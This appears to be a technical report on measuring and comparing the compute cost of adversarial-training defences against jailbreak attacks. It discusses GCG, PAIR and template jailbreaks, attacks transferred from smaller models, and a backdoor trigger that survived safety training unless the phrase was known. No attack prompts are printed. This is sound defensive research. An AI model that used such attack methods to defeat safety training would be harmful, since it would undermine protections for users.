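| Question | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the algorithm need less arithmetic? | FLOPs | Leaves out waiting, data movement and inefficient code |
| Do the published settings support the claimed total? | Passes | Ignores model size and text length |
| How soon will the model be ready? | Elapsed time | Depends on the number of GPUs |
| How much of a cluster will the run occupy? | GPU-hours | Depends on the GPU model and the software |
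| Will the run fit on this GPU? | Peak memory | Changes with batch size and text length |
| What will the run cost? | Money | Changes with prices |
| How much electricity will it use? | Energy | Requires power measurements |

A comparison of defences needs at least one unit that carries over to other hardware, such as FLOPs, and one measured in actual runs, such as GPU-hours. A developer who chose LAT-ReFT for Qwen2.5-3B based on FLOPs alone would expect a 41% reduction in time but get 12.7%. If a comparison reports only GPU-hours, readers can't tell whether a faster method needs less computation or just has better code, and the figures go out of date with the next generation of GPUs.

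Reporting both operations and GPU time also lets readers check one against the other. In the case of R2D2, whose settings are disputed, the attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues counted would take about 238 million trillion FLOPs if each candidate in the search has 100 tokens. Eight A100s running at peak speed for 16 hours could perform only 144 million trillion. The GPUs would have had to run at 165% of their peak speed, so either the program processed far fewer tokens per candidate or the settings were different.

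## Choosing a fair baseline

Even an accurate measurement of a defence's compute means little until someone compares it with another run. Several reference runs are reasonable, and each answers a different question:

| Reference run | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | What the defence adds to a developer's compute budget |
| No-attack control | What the inner loop costs and how much robustness it buys |
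| No-attack control with the same total compute | Whether attacks are a better use of compute than more data or more updates |
| Same defence with fewer attack steps | Whether a new compute-saving technique beats the simplest way to save compute |
| Strongest earlier defence at the same compute | Whether the new method is an advance |

CAT's relative compute depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The whole run takes 234,000 passes, 84,240 of them for utility data. For a developer who would have fine-tuned on the utility data anyway, the defence multiplies the compute by 2.8. Against a no-attack control, which also trains on the harmful requests, the ratio is 2.1. A developer who would otherwise have released the chat model unchanged has a baseline of zero passes, which gives no ratio, and should plan for all 234,000.

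The usual no-attack control makes as many updates as the defence but uses much less compute. If the defence is more robust, the extra compute might have helped as much if used for more training without attacks. An equal-compute control tests this by using the attack's compute for additional updates. When the defence uses ten attack steps, the control can make 7.7 times as many updates as the defence in full fine-tuning, or 11 times as many with an adapter. CAPO trains on two replies for each attacked request, so its ratio is only six. Its control could make 2,160 updates instead of 360, but on the same data that would mean 120 epochs instead of 20. Adding new requests and refusals would make the test fairer than repeating the same data so many times.

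The baseline with fewer attack steps is most important for papers that propose an attack requiring less compute, because anyone can reduce the number of steps, $K$, by changing one setting. A technique that saves 30% of the compute is useful only if it loses less robustness than lowering $K$ to save the same amount.

### The same accelerations for every method

Wong and colleagues set out to show that a single attack step could train a robust image classifier, an approach that researchers had long dismissed as ineffective. Their attack starts at a random point in the permitted set and takes one large step. They also borrowed a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A cyclic one climbs from zero to a maximum and returns to zero, which lets training finish in far fewer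 epochs. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers.

With these techniques, single-step training reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in about six minutes. The paper's introduction compares this with 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD, but neither of those runs used the accelerations. Wong and colleagues then gave the accelerations to all three methods, tuned the maximum learning rate for each one, and measured the time to 45% again:

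| Method | Published version (minutes) | Accelerated version (minutes) | Epochs, accelerated | Seconds per epoch, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 attack steps | 4,965.7 | 17.5 | 10 | 104.9 |
| Free training with 8 replays | 674.4 | 17.4 | 80 | 13.1 |
| Single-step training | – | 6.3 | 15 | 25.4 |

Single-step training is 783 times faster than the published PGD run but only 2.8 times faster than the accelerated PGD run. The rest of the gap came from the accelerations and the published runs' different architectures. Before the accelerations, free training was 7.4 times faster than PGD. It lost that advantage because it still needed 80 epochs with the cyclic learning rate, while PGD needed only 10.

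Some of the remaining gap may come from inefficient code. An accelerated PGD epoch took 8.0 times as long as an epoch of free training, and a single-step epoch 1.9 times as long. These ratios are close to the 8 and 2 that the $K+1$ rule gives when every attack step computes unneeded weight gradients. Without those gradients, the operation counts give 5.7 and 1.7. If running time fell in proportion, PGD would take about 12.4 minutes and single-step training 5.3, and free training would be clearly the slowest of the three. Inefficient attack code adds the most time to the method with the most attack steps, which is usually the older one.

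The comparison also depends on the 45% target. In a longer accelerated run of 68.8 minutes, PGD reached 50.7% accuracy under attack, while the best single-step model reached 46.1% in 12.2 minutes. Single-step training was therefore the faster way to reach 45%, but these runs don't show that it could reach 50%.

The same accelerations don't always work for every method. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, single-step training took 12.1 hours and free training took 52.2. Adding mixed precision to free training cut its time to 38.8 hours, which reduces single-step training's speed-up from 4.3-fold to 3.2-fold. When Wong and colleagues added the other accelerations, free training produced worse models. A fair baseline uses every improvement that helps it, even if the new method uses a different set.

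### Where each run stops

Older methods can also do worse in a comparison because researchers measure them at the wrong point in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD and tested it against attacks throughout training. Its robust error, the share of attacked images it got wrong, fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate drop at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. They call this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5% at the end.

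Researchers generally regarded TRADES, a loss function that balances clean accuracy against robustness, as a substantial improvement on PGD. Its published robust error of 43.4% is eight points lower than that of the PGD model at the end of training. But Rice and colleagues found that the published figure depended on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. In their own TRADES run, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. PGD is slightly ahead when both methods use their best checkpoint, and TRADES is 0.8 points ahead when both train to the end. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone matches the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on PGD.

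Early stopping also reduces the compute the older method needs. The schedule has a second drop in the learning rate at epoch 150, so stopping soon after epoch 100 saves around a third of the updates or more. But deciding when to stop requires attacking some held-out examples during training, and the total should include this compute. These examples should also be separate from the final test set. Rice and colleagues picked their best checkpoints on the test set, which makes the figures for both methods slightly optimistic.

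Cutting a baseline short to match compute can make it unfairly weak, because the improvement comes late in the schedule. A PGD run that stopped at epoch 90 of this schedule would use only 10% less compute than one that stopped at epoch 100, but it would miss the drop in the learning rate and the improvement that follows. A baseline with a smaller budget needs a schedule planned for that budget. The same applies to efficiency claims about ordinary language-model training, such as those that *No Train No Gain* (2023) revisits. No single schedule suits every purpose, however. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, and all of them produced a worse best checkpoint than the schedule with sudden drops.

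Both methods should also get equal tuning. If a team tries 30 settings for its own method but runs the older one once with its published settings, the result partly reflects the extra tuning. The simplest remedy is to give both methods the same number of trial runs and report that number.

Robust overfitting may matter less for language models. The image classifiers trained for over a hundred epochs, whereas CAT runs for two to five. CAPO's 20 epochs on a small set of harmful requests make it more likely. In an equal-compute comparison, a defence that needs less compute per epoch can train for more epochs, but the extra epochs could make the model less robust. Using the compute to train on more data might work better. Among the remedies that Rice and colleagues tested, only training on additional unlabelled images ever beat early stopping, and then only at certain epochs.

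### When one attack step isn't enough

A baseline with few attack steps can fail completely if the researcher sets it up badly, and almost any new technique would then look good beside it. Wong and colleagues show how little it takes. These CIFAR-10 runs all used a single attack step and about 12 minutes of training:

| Starting point | Step size, relative to the permitted radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
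|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed image | 1 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 1 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 1.25 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 2 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Two papers could both report a comparison with single-step training even if one baseline resists 46% of attacks and the other resists none. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, since the least robust baseline in the table has the highest clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under a PGD attack drops suddenly to zero during training. Stopping the two failed runs just before the drop helped only partly. The resulting models resisted 39% and 40% of attacks, but their clean accuracy was about 71%.

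A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at its starting point, and uses it for the whole step. This works only if the gradient points in roughly the same direction across the permitted set. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) uses this property, called gradient alignment, to explain when single-step training succeeds. The paper also found that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse and that free training can collapse too. Its remedy, GradAlign, adds a loss term that keeps the gradients aligned. GradAlign prevented the collapse and produced more robust models than other fast methods, but they were still less robust than models trained with multi-step PGD.

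GradAlign backpropagates through a gradient calculation, which slows training. A single-step run that uses it therefore takes more compute than the formula for $K=1$ gives. PGD with two or three steps might take about the same amount, so it belongs in the comparison as well.

### Ten attack steps, one and none

Xhonneux and colleagues ran two of these controls on Gemma, a language model. They trained it with three versions of CAPO: the standard one with ten attack steps, one with a single step as large as the permitted radius, and one with no attack. They then ran GCG on 40 harmful requests. The pass counts below are calculated on the assumption that every run made 360 updates. The last two columns show the change from the original model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions.

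| Training | Total passes | GCG successes out of 40 | Change in ASR (points) | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 28 | – | – | – |
| CAPO, no attack | 92,160 | 27 | −2.5 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| CAPO, one attack step | 138,240 | 3 | −62.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| CAPO, ten attack steps | 552,960 | 7 | −52.5 | −2.6 | −4.4 |

With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the sample is still large enough to show that the inner loop matters. GCG succeeded on 20 more requests against the no-attack control than against the ten-step model. If the two models were equally robust, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand tests, regardless of how many requests succeeded against both. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Phi-3-Mini without attacks, and repeated both no-attack runs with a different loss function. In all four runs, the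 number of GCG successes was within one of the number against the original model. None of the four had the ten-step run's full compute budget, so more no-attack training might still help, but these results give little reason to expect it.

The test is too small to show that one attack step is better than ten, because the results differ by only four requests. In the case most favourable to the one-step model, it resisted four requests on which the ten-step model failed, and never did worse. Even if the two models were equally robust, four differences would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates run from about 2% to 20% for the one-step model and from 7% to 33% for the ten-step model, so even a modest advantage for ten steps is possible. If the true rates were 7.5% and 17.5%, detecting the difference four times out of five would take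 about 170 requests per model. These calculations account only for the choice of requests, and retraining each model with a different random seed could change the results further.

Xhonneux and colleagues describe the two versions as comparably robust, which fits the evidence. Their one-step run used a quarter as many passes as the other version and only 1.5 times as many as the no-attack control. It lost slightly more on the ARC questions, and they tested it only against GCG. Even so, anyone who proposes a way to reduce CAPO's compute should first show that it beats the one-step version.

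The test was probably small because of the compute that evaluation needs. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update on a seven-billion-parameter model, so 360 updates would take about 19 minutes on an A100. *HarmBench* reports 20 minutes per test case, so attacking 40 requests would take over 13 hours. Training another control therefore adds very little compute, but testing it properly can take many times more.

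The choice of reference also changes how much the defence appears to reduce usefulness. Ten-step CAPO scored 2.6 points lower than the original Gemma on the easy ARC questions and 4.4 lower on the challenge set, but 12.0 and 15.1 lower than the no-attack control, whose scores went up. On Phi-3-Mini, the no-attack run lost 2.1 points on the easy questions and 5.9 on the challenge set relative to the original model, while ten-step CAPO gained 0.5 and lost 5.3, so the attacks themselves did not visibly lower ARC scores.

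### LAT-ReFT and LAT with fewer attack steps

LAT-ReFT trains a small module using representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. He and colleagues estimate that it saves an average of 29.6% of LAT's FLOPs. On Llama-3.1-8B, the module contains only 0.0066% of the parameters. Each activation in that model consists of 4,096 numbers. At one layer, the module replaces the activation's components along 64 directions with learned values and keeps the rest. It edits only the tokens at the end of the input, where the test attacks append their text. Editing the last 20 tokens instead of just the last one reduced GCG's success rate on Pythia from 61% to 26%.

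LAT-ReFT also saves compute by running its attack on a pruned copy of the model, called a surrogate. Each layer contains a block of neurons that processes every token separately, and these blocks hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters. He and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then summing the absolute values over a small set of ordinary examples. They remove the lowest-scoring quarter. LAT-ReFT then uses PGD to find a perturbation on the pruned copy and applies it to the full model for the training update.

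The choice of which neurons to prune matters a great deal. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the training attack used the full model and 33% when it used the pruned copy. GCG succeeded 95% of the time when a random quarter of the neurons was removed instead, and 89% when half of the neurons were removed by score.

Both parts of the method reduce robustness as well as compute. The next table gives the main results on 100 film-review examples. The last column, calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix, shows how many attack steps LAT could take with the same compute as LAT-ReFT. LAT usually takes eight.

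| Model | LAT (trillion FLOPs per step) | LAT-ReFT (trillion FLOPs per step) | Saving | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, LAT-ReFT | LAT attack steps at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 16.3% | 2% | 15% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 41.0% | 10% | 26% | 3.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 31.5% | 14% | 33% | 4.3 |

He and colleagues openly report the loss of robustness and call it moderate. But they report LAT only with eight attack steps, so their results don't show whether LAT-ReFT is a better way to save compute than running LAT with six steps on Llama, four on Pythia or three on Qwen. If six-step LAT kept GCG's success rate on Llama below 15%, it would be more robust than LAT-ReFT for the same number of operations. The one-step result on Gemma makes this plausible, although three steps on Qwen is a much larger reduction than six on Llama.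 Even then, LAT-ReFT would have far lower peak memory, since LAT with fewer attack steps would still train every weight.

The formulas also allow the saving to be split by source, as a share of LAT's compute per step:

| Source of the saving | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter backward pass in the model update | 11.8% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| One forward pass fewer outside the attack | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
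| Attack at a higher layer | 0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Pruned copy | 0% | 11.1% | 12.4% |

Two of these savings are also possible with LAT. Its extra forward pass only records the shape of the activations, which a program could store after the first batch. On Qwen, LAT attacks layer 8, while LAT-ReFT attacks layer 18, where the backward pass is shorter. He et al. chose layer 8 for LAT because it was the best setting in a sweep, so attacking a higher layer might reduce robustness somewhat. But the compute this saves comes from the choice of layer, not from the new method.

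The natural baseline for the pruned copy on its own is LAT-ReFT with fewer attack steps on the full model. On both Qwen and Pythia, eight steps on the pruned copy take as much compute as about six and a half on the full model. On Pythia, pruning raised GCG's success rate by seven points. Dropping one or two attack steps might have reduced robustness less, and would have needed no neuron scores.

The zero for pruning on Llama is puzzling, since He and colleagues say they removed a quarter of the neurons in all their remaining experiments. Their figure of 139.8 trillion FLOPs matches the formula for an unpruned copy. With pruning, the total would be about 118 trillion and the saving 29% instead of 16%. LAT would then be limited to four or five attack steps to match that total. The published average may therefore understate the saving.

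The number of attack steps also affects the comparison with CAT, which used ten. CAT could match LAT-ReFT's compute with about seven steps on Llama, four on Qwen and five on Pythia. GCG's success rate against ten-step CAT was 8% on Llama, 35% on Qwen and 19% on Pythia, and CAT was more robust than LAT-ReFT on two of the three models. Whether CAT would still be more robust on those two with fewer steps is also an open question.

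The saving over R2D2 depends heavily on how R2D2 is configured. It is 27-fold on Llama but only about eightfold on Qwen and Pythia. He and colleagues halved R2D2's batch size on Llama to keep clean accuracy from collapsing, which spread the compute for each round of attacks over half as many training examples. They also set the number of R2D2 rounds for each model by the compute they had, and say that more rounds might have made R2D2 more robust.

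LAT-ReFT itself may have room to improve. On Llama, GCG's success rate was 94% with four directions in the module, 56% with 32, and 15% with 64, the largest number that He and colleagues report. Doubling the number of directions again would add almost nothing to the FLOPs per step.

Which earlier defence is the strongest depends on the task. He and colleagues also tested Pythia on spam detection and on a password-matching task with very short inputs:

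| Task | GCG success, R2D2 | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Spam detection | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| Password matching | 4% | 88% | 52% |

On spam detection, LAT-ReFT beats LAT on both compute and robustness, so the missing runs with fewer steps matter less there. Tuning might explain part of that lead, because the layers LAT-ReFT attacks and edits vary by task, while the sweep He and colleagues describe for LAT covers only the film reviews. LAT-ReFT also beats LAT on password matching, but neither is a good baseline for the next method there, because only R2D2 stops most of the attacks, though it uses far more compute than the other two.

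## How much compute a given level of robustness takes

On Llama-3.1-8B, LAT-ReFT took less compute per step than LAT, but GCG still succeeded against the finished model 15% of the time. A developer who needs that rate below 5% can't use the LAT-ReFT model. Compute per step doesn't measure how many steps a method needs or how robust the model eventually gets. With an attack that uses less compute, training may take longer, or robustness may level off too early.

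### Compute-to-target

Compute-to-target is the defence compute that a run has used when the ASR falls to a chosen threshold and stays there, provided that the model is still useful. In symbols,

$$C_\tau = \min\{\,c : \mathrm{ASR}(c)\le\tau \;\text{ and }\; U(c)\ge U_0-\epsilon\,\},$$

where $c$ is the defence compute so far, $\tau$ is the threshold, $U$ is a measure of usefulness, $U_0$ is its value before the defence, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the developer will accept. Both conditions should also hold at the next checkpoint, because an ASR measured on a few hundred examples can dip below the threshold by luck. If a run never meets them, its compute-to-target is unknown, and all that anyone can say is that it exceeds the compute of the run.

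A cost-robustness curve plots the ASR against defence compute, and compute-to-target is the compute at which the curve crosses the threshold. In this invented example, two defences differ only in the number of attack steps. One unit is the compute of an ordinary full fine-tuning update, so by the earlier formula an update takes 1.67 units with one attack step and 7.67 with ten.

| Updates | One attack step: compute | One attack step: ASR | Ten attack steps: compute | Ten attack steps: ASR |
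|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 167 | 40% | 767 | 28% |
| 200 | 333 | 24% | 1,533 | 12% |
| 400 | 667 | 17% | 3,067 | 5% |
| 1,600 | 2,667 | 12% | 12,267 | 4% |

For a target of 25%, the one-step defence needs 333 units of compute and the ten-step defence needs 1,533. For a target of 12%, the one-step defence needs 2,667 units and the ten-step defence still needs 1,533. For a target of 5%, the ten-step defence needs 3,067 units and the one-step defence never reaches it. A one-step update takes less than a quarter of the compute of a ten-step update, so ranking the defences by compute per update would put the one-step defence first for all three targets.

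The usefulness condition can also change the answer. If the one-step model began refusing ordinary questions after 1,000 updates, its result at 1,600 wouldn't count, and the model would have no compute-to-target for 12% either.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Two teams with some members in common measured how robustness grows with compute on CIFAR-10. One team, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), trained 320 classifiers for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, using over ten thousand GPU-hours. They varied the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps (from one to ten) and epochs, and the use of synthetic images. They sorted the runs into 19 bins by training FLOPs, took the most robust model in each bin, and fitted a power law. Accuracy under attack grew as FLOPs to the power 0.01, while electricity cost grew as FLOPs to the power 0.95.

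With an exponent of 0.01, a hundred times the compute would raise an accuracy of 57% only to about 60%. The fit is almost useless for estimating the compute needed to reach a target accuracy, because the curve is nearly flat and a small error in the exponent changes the estimate enormously. With an exponent of exactly 0.01, raising accuracy by a tenth, from 60% to 66%, would take about 14,000 times the compute. But the published exponent is rounded, and any true value between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, so the increase needed could be anywhere from about 600 times to 190 million times.

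The fit also describes one team's runs, not the limits of the method. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%, while the leading published model at the time reached about 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but they got 59.92% and couldn't explain the gap. They trained each setting only once because the largest took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

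Bartoldson and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in 2024, largely by using more data. The earlier study added at most one million synthetic images and trained on them repeatedly. The later one generated up to 100 million per image generator for its scaling experiments, and its models saw almost every image only once. The team fitted the loss as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

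where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $B'$ and $E'$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. A formula of this kind shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more images.

By this measure, the leading model of the time was too large for its training budget. A compute-efficient setting matched its robustness with 20% fewer training FLOPs. With the same training compute, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images beat the earlier 267-million-parameter network by about one percentage point. In this case, using less compute per step was the better choice because it allowed many more steps. The team's best model reached 73.71% and took over $10^{21}$ FLOPs.

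The term $E'$ doesn't shrink with compute, and it limits accuracy to about 90%. Under this fit, no amount of compute would reach a target of 95%. Even matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs.

The human figure is only about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had three of their own team label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best model. From those labels and GPT-4's, they judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some, the attack had made one animal look like another. Part of the model's remaining error therefore came from flaws in the test, which no amount of training could fix. Tests of chatbots carry a similar risk, because a judge model that mistakes some harmless replies for harmful ones will keep the measured ASR above zero however robust the chatbot is.

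### Adversarial training in rounds on language models

Howe and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2025. They adversarially trained models from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, whether two passwords matched, or which of two words was longer. They used only Pythia for the last two tasks. Success on these tasks is easy to check, and even very small models can do most of them, so model sizes can be compared across three orders of magnitude.

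Each model first trained on 20,000 ordinary examples, then went through rounds of adversarial training. Each round attacked 200 examples with GCG, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. Attacked examples made up a fifth of the training data in the first round and four-fifths from the fourth round on. An attack of fixed strength soon stopped working, so the number of GCG steps per example rose from 8 to 64 over the run. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, to keep total compute roughly similar.

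The researchers logged the forward and backward passes in every round, converted them to FLOPs, and kept separate totals for training and search. Each GCG step tests 128 candidates and so takes about $260NT$. With every text processed in full, the first round's search takes $416{,}000NT$ and its training takes $6{,}000NT$. The search therefore accounts for a calculated 98.6% of the first round's compute, and 99.8% of the last round's. If the program stores the activations for a 300-token email and reprocesses only the last 15 tokens, the search's share falls to 78% in the first round and 97% in the last. In either case, a report of the training compute alone would leave out most of the compute used with these settings.

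Howe and colleagues express the total as a share of pretraining, the original training on general text. Every Pythia model saw about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took $6N$ times that number, and dividing by it cancels the effect of model size on the compute per pass. The team also used these shares to check their logs. The same number of attack steps should take the same share of pretraining at every size, but the figure for the largest model was too low because the code had missed some operations when it ran on several GPUs. The team scaled that figure up to match the others.

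Defence compute as a share of pretraining compute is harder to compare between model families. Qwen2.5's developers haven't published how many tokens each size was trained on, but Howe and colleagues estimate 10.5 trillion for most sizes, 35 times as many as for Pythia. The same defence on a model of the same size would therefore take 1/35 as large a share for Qwen2.5 as for Pythia.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate but more FLOPs in total, because each round used more.

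The team also estimated how much compute an attacker would need per input to succeed 2% of the time. It rose with the compute used for adversarial training, but less than in proportion, so attacks succeed more often when both sides double their compute. If it rose as the square root, to take a hypothetical case, the defender would have to quadruple their compute to make the attacker double theirs. However, for the same amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continues, Howe and colleagues suggest, large enough models would eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

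The compute totals don't show whether the defender or the attacker uses more overall, because the defender trains the model once, whereas the attacker uses more compute for each new input. The comparison also counts only adversarial training as defence compute, which leaves out the compute for pretraining a larger model even if the developer chose that model for its robustness. The team expects that training with attacks on embeddings or activations, which take less compute, could change the slopes in the defender's favour, but they trained only with attacks on text.

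### Compute-to-target as models grow

Howe and colleagues published the defence compute and ASR of their checkpoints. Canale (2026) used this data in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* to measure compute-to-target directly. The study is a single-author preprint, but Canale registered the method, code and decision rule in advance. To meet the target, a checkpoint and the next one tested both had to have an ASR of at most 10% against a 128-step GCG attack on 500 examples, with accuracy on unattacked examples within two points of its starting value. The compute included the search.

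On the spam task, all 16 runs reached the target, two for each of eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Compute-to-target grew as $N^{0.60}$. The results for the other tasks were similar:

| Task | Exponent of compute-to-target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

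An exponent of 0.60 means that doubling the model's size raises the defence compute needed by about half. The largest model in the analysis has 342 times as many parameters as the smallest and, by this fit, needs 33 times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to size in this family, so defence compute falls as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

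Howe and colleagues compare absolute FLOPs and call larger models less compute-efficient, while Canale compares FLOPs with the size of the pretraining budget and says that scaling helps. Both are right about the same runs. The absolute figure is more useful for a team with a fixed number of GPU-hours for safety work, and the share is more useful for a laboratory that sets aside a fixed percentage of its training compute.

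The training recipe changed with model size, which weakens the result. The attack gained about one GCG step per round in runs with 60 rounds, and about 11 in runs with five. Small models therefore spent many rounds training against weak attacks, which probably inflated their compute-to-target and made the exponent look lower than it is. Canale repeated the analysis on the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion.

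Extrapolating to larger models adds more uncertainty. Going from 2.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the spam exponent implies 7.2 times as much defence compute, with a range of 4 to 13 times across the exponent's interval. These estimates assume that the power law continues to hold. Canale proves that when a total is the sum of several power laws, a fit to small models underestimates the total for large ones, because the fastest-growing term dominates only at larger sizes. The spam data showed some sign of this upward bend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

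The clearest case of a low-compute attack that failed comes from the same data. Howe and colleagues also trained models against suffixes of random tokens, with no gradient to guide the search. They tried up to 1,024 suffixes per example at the start of a run and 2,048 at the end. At one forward pass each, that is at most $2{,}048NT$ and then $4{,}096NT$, compared with $2{,}080NT$ and then $16{,}640NT$ for GCG (arithmetic). By the end, the random search therefore used no more than a quarter as much compute per example. But no checkpoint of any size, on any of the four tasks, got the ASR against GCG down to 10%. The lowest values were between 15% and 35%. Nobody knows how much compute training with random search would take to reach 10%, or whether it could reach it at all.

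Canale then ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, this time using the same recipe for every size. The pilot measured other kinds of safety training, with no inner loop. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct stated preferences for things like power grew as $N^{0.48}$. The test most relevant to adversarial training used a planted backdoor, a hidden phrase that made the model misbehave. When the training data included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour. When it didn't, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes tested. Training on the phrase took very little compute, so the difficulty lay in finding it, which is the purpose of the search in adversarial training.

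### The attacker's compute

The ASR depends on both the defender's compute and the attacker's. A cost-robustness curve fixes the attacker's budget and varies the defender's. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) instead takes finished models and varies the attacker's budget. Its risk-compute curves show the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded after a given average number of FLOPs per request, and its main measure is the compute at which that share reaches 50%. The idea comes from classical computer security, which rates a system by the work needed to break it.

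They tested ten models with GCG and two other attacks. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, and JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, such as a role-play. These are some of the results on the HarmBench requests, in trillions of FLOPs to 50% success:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
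| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

"Not reached" means not within ten attack steps, which is a small budget for GCG. *MixAT* used 500 steps in its tests.

The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute to break with GCG as the smaller one. Most of that increase would occur even if the attack needed no more steps, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each pass through it takes more compute. Absolute attacker FLOPs therefore make any large model look robust. Howe and colleagues avoid this by dividing attacker compute by pretraining compute, but a defender who wants to know how much compute an attack would take needs the absolute number.

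The totals also include a judge model that decides after each step whether the attack has succeeded. According to the paper, the judge has eight billion parameters and processes 1,800 to 2,200 tokens at a time, which would take at least 29 trillion FLOPs per answer. Yet the whole JailBroken attack on the smallest model took 8.2 trillion, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The published totals would fit a judge input of about 500 tokens. Even at that length, the judge would account for nearly all of the attack's compute on the smallest model, and including it would make the difference between small and large models look smaller than it is.

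An attacker can also save compute by searching for suffixes on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues found GCG suffixes on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them against Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of requests, and running the search for longer didn't help. They pose no threat to a developer whose target for attack success is above 15%, but a developer aiming for 2% has to count them among the attacks that take the least compute.

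Later training can also reduce robustness. Tülu 3, an open chatbot model, has a public copy from each stage of its training. The compute that the JailBroken attack needed to reach a 50% ASR fell from 52.4 trillion FLOPs after supervised fine-tuning to 25.7 trillion for the final model. A developer who trains a model further after adding a defence should measure the ASR again at the end.

### Fixing the test attack

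The last two rows of the table show why researchers have to choose the test attack before comparing defences. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. Breaking it took more compute than breaking the original when the attack was PAIR or JailBroken, but less when it was GCG. Developers who chose their test after seeing these results could report either a gain or a loss in robustness.

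The attacker's compute budget matters as much as the choice of attack. Under PAIR, the original model is more robust than SafeRL at low attacker compute but less robust at high. In Canale's analysis, cutting the test attack from 128 GCG steps to 32 or 64 lowered the spam exponent from 0.60 to 0.50. A weak test can also make a short training run look sufficient, which makes the run's compute-to-target too low.

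The description should also include where in the text the attack acts. Howe and colleagues trained their models on GCG suffixes at the end of the text. The models also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack on the same position, and the larger models kept most of their robustness when the attack string was 90% of the way through the text. No model reliably resisted the string when it came at the beginning. A classifier could thus have a compute-to-target of 0.03% of pretraining for suffixes but no compute-to-target for prefixes, because it never reaches the target.

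To hold the attack fixed across models, GCG has to search afresh against each one with the same number of steps, candidates and restarts, rather than reuse the same attacked prompts. This also gives the attacker roughly equal FLOPs if the models are the same size. If their sizes differ, equal steps and equal FLOPs are different tests, so researchers have to state which they used.

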